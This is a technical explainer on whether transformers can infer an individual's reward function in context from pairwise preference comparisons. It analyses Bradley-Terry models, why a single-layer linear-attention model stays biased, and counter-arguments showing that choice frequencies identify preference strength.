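# Inferring a reward function in context from preference examples: what transformers achieve and where they fail

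## The problem: predicting a new person's choices from a few comparisons

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores an AI system's possible outputs, giving higher scores to those people like more. Developers fit it to records of people choosing between two outputs, then train a language model to produce outputs that score well. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually uses one reward model for everybody. In-context reward inference instead uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The transformer receives a handful of one person's choices and predicts that person's next choice without being retrained.

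A model needs to adapt to the person because pooling everyone's choices gives wrong predictions when people disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe an imaginary chatbot that advises college applicants. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, while the other 20% badly need to know about it. If the data don't include income and both groups have firm preferences, the best a pooled model can do is predict an 80% chance that any given user prefers other content. This prediction is wrong for both groups, and the chatbot learns to leave out the grant.

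Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, given unlimited data on randomly drawn pairs, the pooled fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option is preferred to another. This count reflects how often people prefer an option but not how strongly, so a small gain for the majority can outweigh a large loss for the minority.

When the reward has to be a weighted sum of features, the fitted reward can rank one option above another even though everyone prefers the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that, for a broad class of loss functions including the standard one, there are populations in which this happens. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Qin and colleagues showed that pairwise choices from a mixed group do not identify the mix of preferences behind them,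 so an analyst cannot always separate those preferences afterwards.

One could instead fit a separate reward model for each known group. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, object that this requires choosing the groups in advance, and that a person who fits none of them requires new data and more training. They propose keeping each person's choices together and having the model infer that person's reward from them.

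### Choices, features and rewards

A preference demonstration consists of two options, A and B, and a label $z$, which is $+1$ if the person preferred B and $-1$ if they preferred A. Each option has a list of numerical features $\phi$. The reward is linear if it equals $\phi^\top\theta$, a weighted sum of the features, where the reward parameters $\theta$ are the weights this person gives them. Only the differences between the two options affect the choice, so the options can be represented by the difference feature $\tilde\phi = \phi(B) - \phi(A)$.

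The Bradley-Terry model turns a difference in reward into a probability:

$$P(z = +1) = \sigma(\tilde\phi^\top\theta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

For example, a reader of chatbot replies might care about two features, detail and formality, with $\theta = (1.5, -0.5)$, meaning she likes detail and mildly dislikes formality. If reply B is one unit more detailed and one unit less formal than reply A, then $\tilde\phi = (1, -1)$, the difference in reward is $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$, and she picks B with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. If B is one unit more detailed but three units more formal, the two effects cancel and she picks B with probability $0.5$.

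The Bradley-Terry model makes a fairly strong assumption about people. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive it by assuming that each option has a fixed true value plus a personal bias, and that differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. Gaussian differences would give a different model. People also sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a single score for each option cannot reproduce. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that when the assumption fails, fitting still returns the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the data.

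*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a mixed population's choices can fail to fit any single Bradley-Terry model even if each member's choices fit one. The Bradley-Terry assumption is therefore easier to defend for one person at a time, which is how the in-context approach uses it.

### Training over many people

In-context learning means adapting to a new task from examples in the input while the network's own weights stay fixed. A network can acquire the ability by training on a very large number of small tasks. In the preference setting each task is a person:

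1. Sample a person, meaning a value of $\theta$, from a training population.
2. Draw $N$ pairs of options and label each one at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for that $\theta$.
3. Put the $N$ labelled pairs into the input, followed by one more pair, the query, without its label.
4. Compute the network's probability for the query and compare it with the label that the person gave. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to that label.
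5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss, then start again with another person.

At test time the weights are frozen. The network receives a query and $M$ labelled pairs from a new person, and returns a probability. $M$ can differ from $N$. The new person is an in-distribution user if their $\theta$ comes from the training population, and an out-of-distribution user if it comes from a different one. Nobody knows a real person's $\theta$, but the loop needs only their recorded choices.

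Earlier work used the same recipe on simpler problems. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on 32 million linear functions of 20 variables, using a new function for each prompt. Its normalised squared error on an unseen function was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorisation cannot explain this, because even the best-fitting function from training would have left an error of about 0.2. But the labels were exact numbers, and 20 of them completely determine 20 unknown weights. A preference label is noisy and carries at most one bit, so preference inference should need many more examples.

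### Two ideal procedures to compare against

To judge a transformer one needs to know how well anyone could do with the same $M$ pairs. One standard is logistic regression. With a linear reward, the Bradley-Terry model simply is logistic regression on the difference features, so a statistician would pick the $\hat\theta$ that makes the observed labels most probable,

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{l=1}^{M} \log \sigma(z_l\,\tilde\phi_l^\top\theta),$$

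and predict $\sigma(\tilde\phi_q^\top\hat\theta)$ for the query pair $\tilde\phi_q$. This uses nothing except the new person's own choices.

Bayesian prediction starts instead from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the kinds of people one might meet. It reweights every $\theta$ by how well that value explains the $M$ labels, and averages the resulting predictions:

$$P(z_q = +1 \mid \text{data}) = \int \sigma(\tilde\phi_q^\top\theta)\,p(\theta \mid \text{data})\,d\theta, \qquad p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{l=1}^{M}\sigma(z_l\,\tilde\phi_l^\top\theta).$$

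Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) proved in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* that the loss in a training loop like the one above equals the average cross-entropy between the Bayesian prediction given by this formula and the network's output. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two agree, so the network reproduces the Bayesian rule if it can represent that rule and training reaches the minimum. The prior is then the population the training people came from. Nobody has to write that prior down, and the network computes no integral at test time.

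Both conditions can fail, so *Learning Source Structure* (2026), a study of transformers that predict sequences, compares trained networks with the Bayesian prediction without assuming that they follow it. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) calls the distance between a network's prediction and the Bayesian one the Bayes Gap.

Neither standard is right for every user. No method can beat Bayesian prediction with the correct prior on average over in-distribution users. But for an unusual user who supplies a lot of data, logistic regression may well predict better, because it doesn't start from a prior that fits that user poorly. A Bayesian logistic learner with a neutral prior falls between the two. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) includes one as a comparison method, which starts every user from the same prior and uses no data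 from other users.

### Why a few comparisons are not enough

Return to the reader with $\theta = (1.5, -0.5)$ and suppose that she has made three choices:

- B was more detailed and less formal, $\tilde\phi = (1, -1)$, and she took B.
- B was more detailed and more formal, $\tilde\phi = (1, 1)$, and she took B.
- B was less detailed and much more formal, $\tilde\phi = (-1, 2)$, and she took A.

She clearly likes detail, but her view of formality is much less clear. Any $\theta$ with a positive weight on detail explains all three choices, provided that the weight on formality is between $-1$ and $0.5$ times the weight on detail. That range includes her true values and also those of a reader who likes formality, such as $(1.5, 0.5)$. The first two choices don't help distinguish these readers, because each reader would have made both choices with probability $0.88 \times 0.73 \approx 0.64$.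 Only the choice of A over a much more formal B helps, since it has probability 0.92 under her true values and 0.62 under the other reader's.

Logistic regression has no finite best estimate of $\theta$ for these data. Multiplying the true $\theta$ by ten, to $(15, -5)$, raises the joint probability of her three choices from 0.60 to above 0.999, and larger multiples raise it further. Statisticians call such data separated, meaning that some weighting of the features predicts every label correctly. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, work out when this happens with many features. If the labels are fair coin flips, the estimate exists only with more than about two examples per feature, a threshold that goes back to Thomas Cover. Stronger preferences raise the number of examples required.

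Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, give the requirement for Gaussian features without taking a large-sample limit. Up to constant factors, the number of examples must exceed the number of features times the length of $\theta$. The dependence on length is awkward for preference data because people with strong and consistent tastes make the choices that a line separates most easily. Near separation, the fitted probabilities approach 0 and 1.

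Bayesian prediction avoids this problem, but it depends on the training population. Suppose that population contains only the two types of reader above, and the query is a pair in which B is one unit more formal than A and otherwise identical, $\tilde\phi_q = (0, 1)$. The true reader chooses B with probability 0.38. If 90% of the population dislikes formality as she does, the Bayesian prediction after her three choices is 0.39. If 90% likes formality, the same three choices give 0.59, and the predicted choice changes from A to B. With so few demonstrations, much of what looks like learning about the person is prior knowledge of the training population.

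### Three yardsticks

"Accurate" can mean three different things here. A model may pick the option that the person prefers, which needs only the correct sign of $\tilde\phi_q^\top\theta$. It may give the correct probability for the choice. Or it may recover $\theta$ itself. The example separates them:

| Estimate of θ | Probability of B when φ̃ = (1, −1) | Probability of B when φ̃ = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
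| (1.5, −0.5), the true values | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| (15, −5) | above 0.999 | 0.007 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The inflated estimate $(15, -5)$ picks the preferred option in every possible pair but is badly overconfident in nearly all of them. Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a score like this can be good enough for choosing the best of several replies, because that requires only the right order, which any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves. It is not good enough for a system that has to decide when to ask the user, or that weighs one person's strong preference against another's weak one.

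Noise in the reader's choices also limits how accurate any predictor can be. On pairs where she picks B with probability 0.88, the best possible accuracy is 0.88, even for a predictor that knows $\theta$ exactly. Accuracy figures therefore mean little without knowing how noisy the choices were.

Recovering $\theta$ is the most demanding of the three, and it is hard to check because a transformer has no designated place for storing an estimate. Garg and colleagues measured how the output changes when the query changes slightly. For a Bradley-Terry prediction, the corresponding quantity is the slope of the log-odds with respect to $\tilde\phi_q$, which equals $\theta$ if the model is right. A model can also predict the correct probabilities without recovering $\theta$. If detailed replies are always formal to the same degree, every comparison depends only on the sum of the weights on detail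 and formality, so no one can determine each weight separately.

No set of comparisons can reveal everything about the reward. Adding the same constant to every option's reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so it doesn't affect any choice. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt has no effect either, since both replies share the same prompt. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue such ambiguities for several kinds of data and point out that they are harmless whenever all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same decision.

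Under the Bradley-Terry model, choice frequencies determine the scale of $\theta$ only because the model fixes the amount of noise. A person whose weights are twice as large as another's may care twice as much or may just choose more consistently, and we cannot tell which from comparisons alone.

### Small-sample error and asymptotic bias

A prediction from $M$ demonstrations can be wrong because $M$ is small, but this small-sample error shrinks as $M$ grows. In the classical theory that Chardon and colleagues review, the logistic regression estimate $\hat\theta$ approaches $\theta$ at the rate $1/\sqrt{M}$ when the model is correct, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. Asymptotic bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited demonstrations from the same person.

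Logistic regression has no asymptotic bias as long as the Bradley-Terry model holds and the pairs vary in every feature. Bayesian prediction also needs the training distribution to give the true value of $\theta$ positive density. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the weight on different values of $\theta$ then concentrates around the true one. If the population contains only the two readers above, the condition fails for anyone else. The ideal Bayesian would predict the choices of a person who dislikes detail using some blend of the two readers, who both like it, no matter how many comparisons that person supplied.

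A transformer's architecture can also bias its estimate. If no setting of the weights can produce the right answer from the demonstrations, neither longer prompts nor better training will help. Sun, Xu and Wei prove that a single layer of linear attention has this limitation for some users. Experiments with 4 or 16 demonstrations can easily miss such a bias because small-sample error is still large there. Measuring accuracy can miss it at any prompt length. A model whose estimate converges to twice the true $\theta$ picks the preferred option every time, but its probabilities remain wrong however many demonstrations it sees.

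## Proof of failure: why one layer of linear attention stays biased

Sun and colleagues analyse about the smallest network that still counts as a transformer, a single attention layer with one trainable matrix. Its prediction can be written as a one-line formula, so one can work out exactly where the asymptotic bias comes from and which users it affects.

### What the layer computes

The input is a matrix with one column per comparison. Each column lists the features of option A, the features of option B and the label $z$. The last column holds the query pair, with a placeholder instead of a label. A fixed matrix multiplication subtracts A's features from B's, which leaves

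$$\tilde E = \begin{bmatrix}\tilde\phi_1 & \cdots & \tilde\phi_N & \tilde\phi_q\\ z_1 & \cdots & z_N & *\end{bmatrix}.$$

An attention layer changes each column by adding a weighted combination of all the columns. Ordinary transformers pass the weights through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention leaves the softmax out:

$$F(\tilde E) = \tilde E + W^V \tilde E\,\frac{\tilde E^\top W^{KQ}\tilde E}{N}.$$

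Sun and colleagues set almost every entry of the two weight matrices to zero. The only non-zero entry of $W^V$ is a 1 that copies the labels. The only non-zero part of $W^{KQ}$ is a $d \times d$ block $U$, where $d$ is the number of features, and training adjusts nothing else. With 0 as the placeholder, the bottom right entry of $F$ is an average over the demonstrations. The logistic function turns it into a probability:

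$$\hat P(z_q = +1) = \sigma(\hat\mu^\top U\tilde\phi_q), \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} z_l\,\tilde\phi_l.$$

During training, the average runs over $N$ demonstrations instead of $M$. The vector $\hat\mu$ is the preference moment computed from a finite sample, and $U$ is the readout matrix. The correct probability is $\sigma(\theta^\top\tilde\phi_q)$, so $U^\top\hat\mu$ is the layer's estimate of $\theta$.

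For the three choices made by the reader with $\theta = (1.5, -0.5)$, multiplying each difference feature by its label gives $(1,-1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-2)$, so $\hat\mu = (1, -0.67)$. If $U$ is twice the identity matrix, the estimate of $\theta$ is $(2, -1.33)$. That is too negative on formality but not absurd, whereas logistic regression had no finite estimate for these data. The moment is an average, so it can never be longer than the longest difference feature in the prompt, however consistent the choices. This limit is useful when there are only a few comparisons, but it becomes harmful when there are millions.

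### Training finds the best readout matrix

A wrong prediction could simply mean that training went badly. Theorem 1 of Sun and colleagues closes off this explanation. It assumes that the difference features have bounded length, that training keeps $U$ inside a ball of fixed radius, and that neither the features nor the moments of the training population all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Let $L_N(U)$ be the expected cross-entropy loss with $N$ demonstrations per training prompt, and $\bar L(U)$ the same loss with the exact moment in place of the sampled one. The theorem states that:

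- both losses are strongly convex in $U$, so each has exactly one minimum and gradient descent has no other place to get stuck;
- the two losses differ by at most a constant times $1/N$;
- their minimisers $U_N^*$ and $\bar U^*$ also differ by at most a constant times $1/N$.

Convexity holds because the log-odds $\hat\mu^\top U\tilde\phi_q$ are linear in the entries of $U$. Training the layer is therefore an ordinary logistic regression with $d^2$ coefficients, whose inputs are the products of one entry of the moment and one entry of the query. The rate is $1/N$ rather than $1/\sqrt N$ because the sampling error in $\hat\mu$ has mean zero. Its first-order effect on the loss cancels, which leaves a term proportional to its variance. (One step of the proof equates the second moments of $\hat\mu$ and $\mu$ and so ignores this variance. The missing term could only make the loss more convex, so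 the result stands.)

The loss averages over the entire training population, so the error can't come from having too few people in the training data either. With short training prompts, the learned matrix $U_N^*$ differs somewhat from $\bar U^*$, and longer prompts at test time don't correct that, but this part of the error vanishes as $N$ grows. Any remaining error would occur even with the best possible readout matrix.

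### What the preference moment becomes with unlimited data

Suppose a person with parameters $\theta$ supplies endless comparisons. For a given pair, the average label is the probability of $+1$ minus the probability of $-1$:

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid \tilde\phi] = \sigma(\tilde\phi^\top\theta) - \bigl(1-\sigma(\tilde\phi^\top\theta)\bigr) = \tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\tilde\phi^\top\theta\right).$$

Averaging over pairs gives the limit of the preference moment,

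$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\tilde\phi^\top\theta\right)\tilde\phi\right].$$

The logistic function is strictly increasing, so the predicted probabilities are right for every query only if the scores inside it agree. If the layer is to work for everyone, it needs

$$U^\top\mu(\theta) = \theta \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

This is nearly achievable for weak preferences, because $\tanh(x)$ is close to $x$ near zero. Then $\mu(\theta)$ is close to $\tfrac12\Sigma\theta$, where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi\tilde\phi^\top]$, and $U = 2\Sigma^{-1}$ approximately recovers $\theta$. For strong preferences, $\tanh$ levels off at $\pm1$. A person who picks the more detailed reply 99% of the time therefore has almost the same moment as one who picks it 99.9% of the time, although the second person's weight on detail is about 1.5 times as large.

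Sun and colleagues call the condition "generically impossible" to meet. A stronger result is that, for any features and any readout matrix, the layer is wrong for everyone whose preferences are strong enough. This follows because the length of $\mu(\theta)$ never exceeds the average length of a difference feature, so $U^\top\mu(\theta)$ stays bounded while $\theta$ does not.

Replacing the zeros in the weight matrices with arbitrary entries doesn't remove the bias. The prediction still depends on the prompt only through the product $\tilde E\tilde E^\top/N$. This product contains the average of $\tilde\phi\tilde\phi^\top$, which doesn't depend on the person's choices, the average of $z^2$, which is always 1, and the preference moment. In a long prompt the log-odds therefore take the form $(a + B\mu)^\top\tilde\phi_q$, where the vector $a$ and the matrix $B$ are the same for everybody. This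 expression is also bounded, so it fails in the same way.

### What Theorem 2 states

The formal result is narrower than the argument around it. Theorem 2 of Sun and colleagues states that there exist a distribution of difference features and a population $\mathcal H$ such that, for some $\theta_{\text{new}}$ in the support of $\mathcal H$,

$$\lim_{N,M\to\infty} d_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(\hat P_{\text{new}}, P_{\text{new}} \mid \tilde\phi_q\bigr) > 0 \quad \text{for every } \tilde\phi_q.$$

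With only two labels, the total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities of choosing B.

So this is an existence result. It doesn't claim that the layer fails for every population, or for every person in the population that the proof constructs. "Every query" has to mean every query that can occur in the construction, because any readout matrix gives the correct answer of one half when two options have identical features. Much of the paper is about people unlike those seen in training, but the person for whom the layer fails can belong to the training population.

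Theorem 2 doesn't prove the stronger claim in the paper's introduction that adaptation from binary labels is impossible "even with expressive transformer architectures". The theorem covers only a fixed matrix applied to one average, and it doesn't establish whether the labels themselves contain enough information.

### The one-dimensional proof with numbers

Sun and colleagues prove Theorem 2 with a single feature, say detail, and pairs in which B is either one unit more or one unit less detailed than A, with equal probability. The preference moment is then $\mu(\theta) = \tanh(\theta/2)$, and the readout matrix is a single number $U$. To be right about a given person, it would have to equal

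$$U = \frac{\theta}{\tanh(\theta/2)},$$

which is close to 2 for weak preferences, 2.16 at $\theta = 1$ and 4.15 at $\theta = 4$. Since this ratio increases steadily with the strength of the preference, one value of $U$ can be exactly right for at most one strength.

Training has to settle on some value, and the population decides which. The proof uses a population in which $m = \tanh(\theta/2)$ is uniformly distributed between $-1$ and $1$. The standard logistic distribution for $\theta$ has this property. Setting the derivative of $\bar L$ to zero gives

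$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[m\,\tanh(mU/2)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[m^2] = \tfrac13.$$

The left side increases with $U$, and solving the equation numerically gives $U \approx 2.60$. The predictions with unlimited demonstrations follow directly:

| θ | Preference moment | True probability of the more detailed reply | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.622 | 0.654 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.731 | 0.769 |
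| 2 | 0.762 | 0.881 | 0.879 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.925 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.930 |

The moment can't exceed 1, so no prediction exceeds $\sigma(2.60) \approx 0.931$. The prediction is exactly right only for people whose $\theta$ is about $\pm 1.96$. It is slightly too confident for people with weaker preferences, who make up about three quarters of this population, and not confident enough for the rest.

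The absolute errors never exceed 0.07, but they are more serious for a system that must predict rare choices accurately. A person with $\theta = 4$ picks the less detailed reply 1.8% of the time, while the layer predicts 7.5%. At $\theta = 6$, the true figure is 0.25% and the layer predicts 7.0%.

These values differ from the ones implied by the paper's appendix, which contains an error. The appendix correctly derives $\mu = \tanh(\theta/2)$ but then puts an extra factor of one half in front of it in the condition for the optimum. That turns $\tanh(mU/2)$ into $\tanh(mU/4)$ and doubles the solution to about 5.20. The appendix doesn't solve the equation. It shows only that $U$ must lie below 6, which is a contradiction for anyone with $\theta > 6$, who would need a $U$ above 6. $U$ is still below 6 without the extra factor, so the theorem still holds. The corrected calculation strengthens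 the example, because it shows that the failure affects everybody except those at $\pm1.96$, rather than only those with $\theta > 6$.

Other populations show why the theorem can only assert existence. If everyone in training had $\theta = 2$ or $\theta = -2$, the optimum would be $U = 2.63$ and the layer would be exactly right for everyone. If every $\theta$ were between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the optimum would lie between 2 and 2.05, and no prediction for that population would be off by more than 0.003. But in both cases the layer has learned how strong preferences usually are rather than how to measure their strength, so it can be wrong about someone from outside the population. For a person with $\theta = 4$, the second layer would predict at most 0.88 instead of 0.98.

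### When the error changes the predicted choice

In one dimension, the bias affects only the probabilities. The layer always picks the right option, because the hyperbolic tangent preserves sign and $U$ is positive. With several features, whether it picks the right option depends on how the pairs are distributed.

If the difference features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, a result known as Stein's lemma simplifies the moment to

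$$\mu(\theta) = c(s)\,\Sigma\theta, \qquad c(s) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\operatorname{sech}^2\!\left(\tfrac12\tilde\phi^\top\theta\right)\right],$$

where $s = \sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$ is the typical size of the difference in reward. A readout matrix proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ then returns a positive multiple of $\theta$. It orders every pair of options correctly, and only the scale is off. The multiplier $c(s)$ is 0.47 when $s = 0.5$ and 0.18 when $s = 4$, so the layer shrinks strong preferences relative to weak ones, just as in one dimension.

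This fact is well established in statistics. *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints* (Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina, 2014) proves that, for standard Gaussian features, the expectation of this average of label times feature vector points along the true parameter vector $\theta$, with a length that depends only on the length of $\theta$. A Gaussian feature vector splits into a part along $\theta$ and an independent remainder. The label depends only on the part along $\theta$, so the remainder's contribution averages to zero.

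*The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations* (Plan and Vershynin, 2015) extends the result to any covariance by using least squares, which treats the labels $\pm1$ as ordinary numbers. With unlimited data, the fit equals $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. A linear-attention layer whose readout matrix is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ therefore computes a rescaled least-squares fit, except that it takes the covariance from training instead of estimating it from the new person's pairs.

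Plan and colleagues also give the small-sample error. For labels of $\pm1$, the expected squared distance between the sampled and exact moments is $(d - \|\mu\|^2)/M$. With five features and 16 demonstrations, the typical distance is a little over 0.5, while the exact moment has length at most $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. Sampling noise would therefore probably hide the asymptotic bias.

One advantage of the linear method, which Plan and colleagues stress, is that it works without knowledge of the function that links the score to the label. If people's choices depended on $\tilde\phi^\top\theta$ through a Gaussian noise model rather than a logistic one, the moment would still point in the right direction. But when the function is unknown, the length of $\theta$ cannot be separated from it. Even under the Bradley-Terry model, which fixes that function, recovering the length requires a nonlinear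 function of the moment.

### Rankings that come out reversed

The guarantee for Gaussian features holds only if the readout matrix is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$. Symmetry ensures this if the population's tastes are spread equally over all directions once the features are rescaled to have identity covariance. Other populations can produce a different matrix. Suppose the features are standard Gaussian, half of the training population cares only about detail, with weight $\pm4$, and the other half cares only about formality, with weight $\pm0.5$. A diagonal readout matrix with entries 5.5 and 2.1 (the values of $1/c$ for the two groups) is then exactly right for every person in training, so training will produce it.

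Consider a new user who likes detail and formality equally, $\theta = (1, 1)$. The layer's estimate gives detail about 2.6 times the weight of formality. If B is one unit more detailed but 1.5 units less formal than A, the user prefers A, but the layer predicts B. The layer mispredicts this choice because the user is out of distribution; it has no asymptotic bias for in-distribution users.

When the features aren't Gaussian, the ranking can be wrong even if the population is symmetric. *Non-Gaussian Observations in Nonlinear Compressed Sensing via Stein Discrepancies* (2016) uses a quantity $\alpha$ to measure the error from replacing the non-linear link with a simple inner product. This error is zero if the link is linear, or if the features are independent Gaussians and the link is smooth enough, as the logistic link is. Plan and colleagues report an older result by Li and Duan that covers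 all elliptically symmetric features, including correlated Gaussians. Outside such families, the direction is not guaranteed to be correct.

Suppose that about half the pairs differ only by one unit of detail, about half differ only by one unit of formality, and a negligible share differ in both. Suppose also that the two weights are independent in the training population, each with a standard logistic distribution. The problem then splits into two copies of the one-dimensional example, and the layer's estimate for each weight is $2.60\tanh(\theta_k/2)$.

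Consider a person with $\theta = (6, 3)$, who values detail twice as much as formality. Both weights are so large that the hyperbolic tangent has nearly levelled off, at 0.995 and 0.905. The layer estimates them as 2.59 and 2.35, almost equal. For a pair in which B is one unit more detailed and 1.5 units less formal, $\tilde\phi_q = (1, -1.5)$:

- the true score is $6 - 4.5 = 1.5$, and she picks B with probability 0.82;
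- the predicted score is $2.59 - 3.53 = -0.94$, and the layer gives B a probability of 0.28.

With more demonstrations, the layer would only converge more closely to 0.28. People with preferences this strong are rare in a logistic population, and for weaker preferences the layer reverses only closer choices. With $\theta = (2, 1)$, the estimated ratio of the weights is 1.65 instead of 2. The layer then predicts the wrong choice only when B gives up between 1.65 and 2 units of formality for each unit of detail gained (or the reverse), a trade about which this person is nearly indifferent.

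These examples follow from the layer's formula, but Sun and colleagues don't include them. They matter for interpreting Theorem 2, which is about probabilities and doesn't establish whether the predicted choices are wrong.

### Why the same layer has no bias on Gaussian mixtures

An earlier result seems to conflict with this one. *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same linear-attention layer, with the same zeros in its weight matrices and the same cross-entropy loss. It proves that the layer's predictions approach the true label probabilities, with an error of order $1/N + 1/\sqrt{M}$.

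Their tasks are classification problems. Each task has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, equally common. The feature vectors $x$ of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean, $m_1$ or $m_0$, and a covariance $\Lambda$ that is the same for both classes and for all tasks. The two means also have equal length when measured with $\Lambda^{-1}$. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y = +1 \mid x) = \sigma(x^\top\theta), \qquad \theta = \Lambda^{-1}(m_1 - m_0),$$

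which is the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry model. But the average of label times feature is now

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x] = \tfrac12(m_1 - m_0) = \tfrac12\Lambda\theta.$$

The moment no longer contains a hyperbolic tangent and is exactly linear in $\theta$, so a single matrix $U = 2\Lambda^{-1}$ inverts it for every task. Shen and colleagues prove that training converges to this matrix as $N$ grows.

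The difference comes from how the features are assumed to relate to the task. Sun and colleagues draw the difference features from one distribution, independently of the person. In a Gaussian mixture, the features depend on the task, because a larger $\theta$ puts the class means further apart. With one feature and $\Lambda = 1$, doubling $\theta$ from 4 to 8 moves the class means from $\pm2$ to $\pm4$ and the moment from 2 to 4. With pairs fixed at $\pm1$, the same doubling moves the moment only from 0.964 to 0.999.

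For preferences, the mixture assumption would mean that people with stronger tastes compare options that differ more, by just the right amount. That is hard to defend when a developer chooses the pairs before knowing anything about the person, so the independence assumption of Sun and colleagues seems more natural.

The positive result is also fragile in ways that carry over to preferences. Shen and colleagues note that the layer behaves like linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating Gaussian classes, but with the covariance learned in training rather than estimated from the prompt. In their experiments with three classes, the trained transformers clearly beat ordinary discriminant analysis on short prompts, where there are few examples to estimate from, but the classical method caught up as the prompts grew. The learned covariance becomes a source of error when the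 covariance at test time is different, because the readout matrix still applies the inverse of the training covariance.

The same thing happens with Gaussian preference pairs. Suppose detail and formality had equal variance in training, but the pairs that a new person judges have four times the variance in detail. The layer then overstates her weight on detail by a factor of four relative to formality. If she likes both equally, it will predict that she prefers a reply that is one unit more detailed and two units less formal than the alternative, though she would usually reject it. The pairs she judged are enough to cause this error even if her tastes are typical of the training population.

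Shen and colleagues tested some of these conditions. They trained models on tasks with several covariances, or with class means of unequal length, and then evaluated them on tasks that met the original assumptions. Performance deteriorated more for the single linear layer than for a three-layer transformer with softmax attention.

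## Proofs of what other transformers can do

A short calculation shows that people with different $\theta$ make different choices in the long run, and published constructions show that a transformer can compute $\theta$ from those choices for anyone whose preferences aren't extremely strong. These results contradict Sun and colleagues' claim that no transformer can adapt to unseen people from binary labels, even with unlimited data.

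### Choice frequencies reveal the strength of a preference

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people sometimes pick the worse option, and how often they do so depends on the strength of the preference. Comparisons therefore carry information about the size of $\tilde\phi^\top\theta$ as well as its sign. Sun and colleagues blame the labels because they take a comparison to encode only the sign, which would be right for a person who never picks the worse option.

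The general argument is a derivation from the paper's own definitions, though the paper doesn't contain it. Consider the function

$$A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[2\log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac12\tilde\phi^\top\theta\right)\right].$$

The derivative of $2\log\cosh(x/2)$ is $\tanh(x/2)$, so the gradient of $A$ is exactly the preference moment $\mu(\theta)$. The matrix of second derivatives is

$$\nabla^2 A(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\operatorname{sech}^2\!\left(\tfrac12\tilde\phi^\top\theta\right)\tilde\phi\tilde\phi^\top\right].$$

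Since $\operatorname{sech}^2$ is always positive, this matrix is positive definite whenever the difference features span the space, which Theorem 1 of the same paper assumes. $A$ is then strictly convex, so its gradient never takes the same value at two different points. Two people with different $\theta$ therefore have different preference moments.

Because the second-derivative matrix is invertible, the moments $\mu$ fill an open region with the same number of dimensions as $\theta$. This contradicts the paper's description of the moments as lying on a curved, typically low-dimensional surface that may make different people indistinguishable. The map from $\theta$ to $\mu$ brings strong preferences closer together, but different values of $\theta$ still give different values of $\mu$.

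Logistic regression inverts this map. The loss on one comparison can be rewritten as $\log(1+e^{-zt}) = \log(2\cosh(t/2)) - zt/2$, where $t = \tilde\phi^\top\theta$, so the average loss over $M$ comparisons is

$$\hat L(\theta) = \frac1M\sum_{l=1}^M \log\!\left(2\cosh\!\left(\tfrac12\tilde\phi_l^\top\theta\right)\right) - \tfrac12\,\hat\mu^\top\theta.$$

The loss depends on the labels only through the preference moment $\hat\mu$, so given the pairs, $\hat\mu$ contains all the information the labels carry about $\theta$, for any number of labels. With unlimited comparisons from a person whose true parameters are $\theta^*$, the gradient of the loss becomes $\tfrac12(\mu(\theta) - \mu(\theta^*))$, which is zero only at $\theta = \theta^*$.

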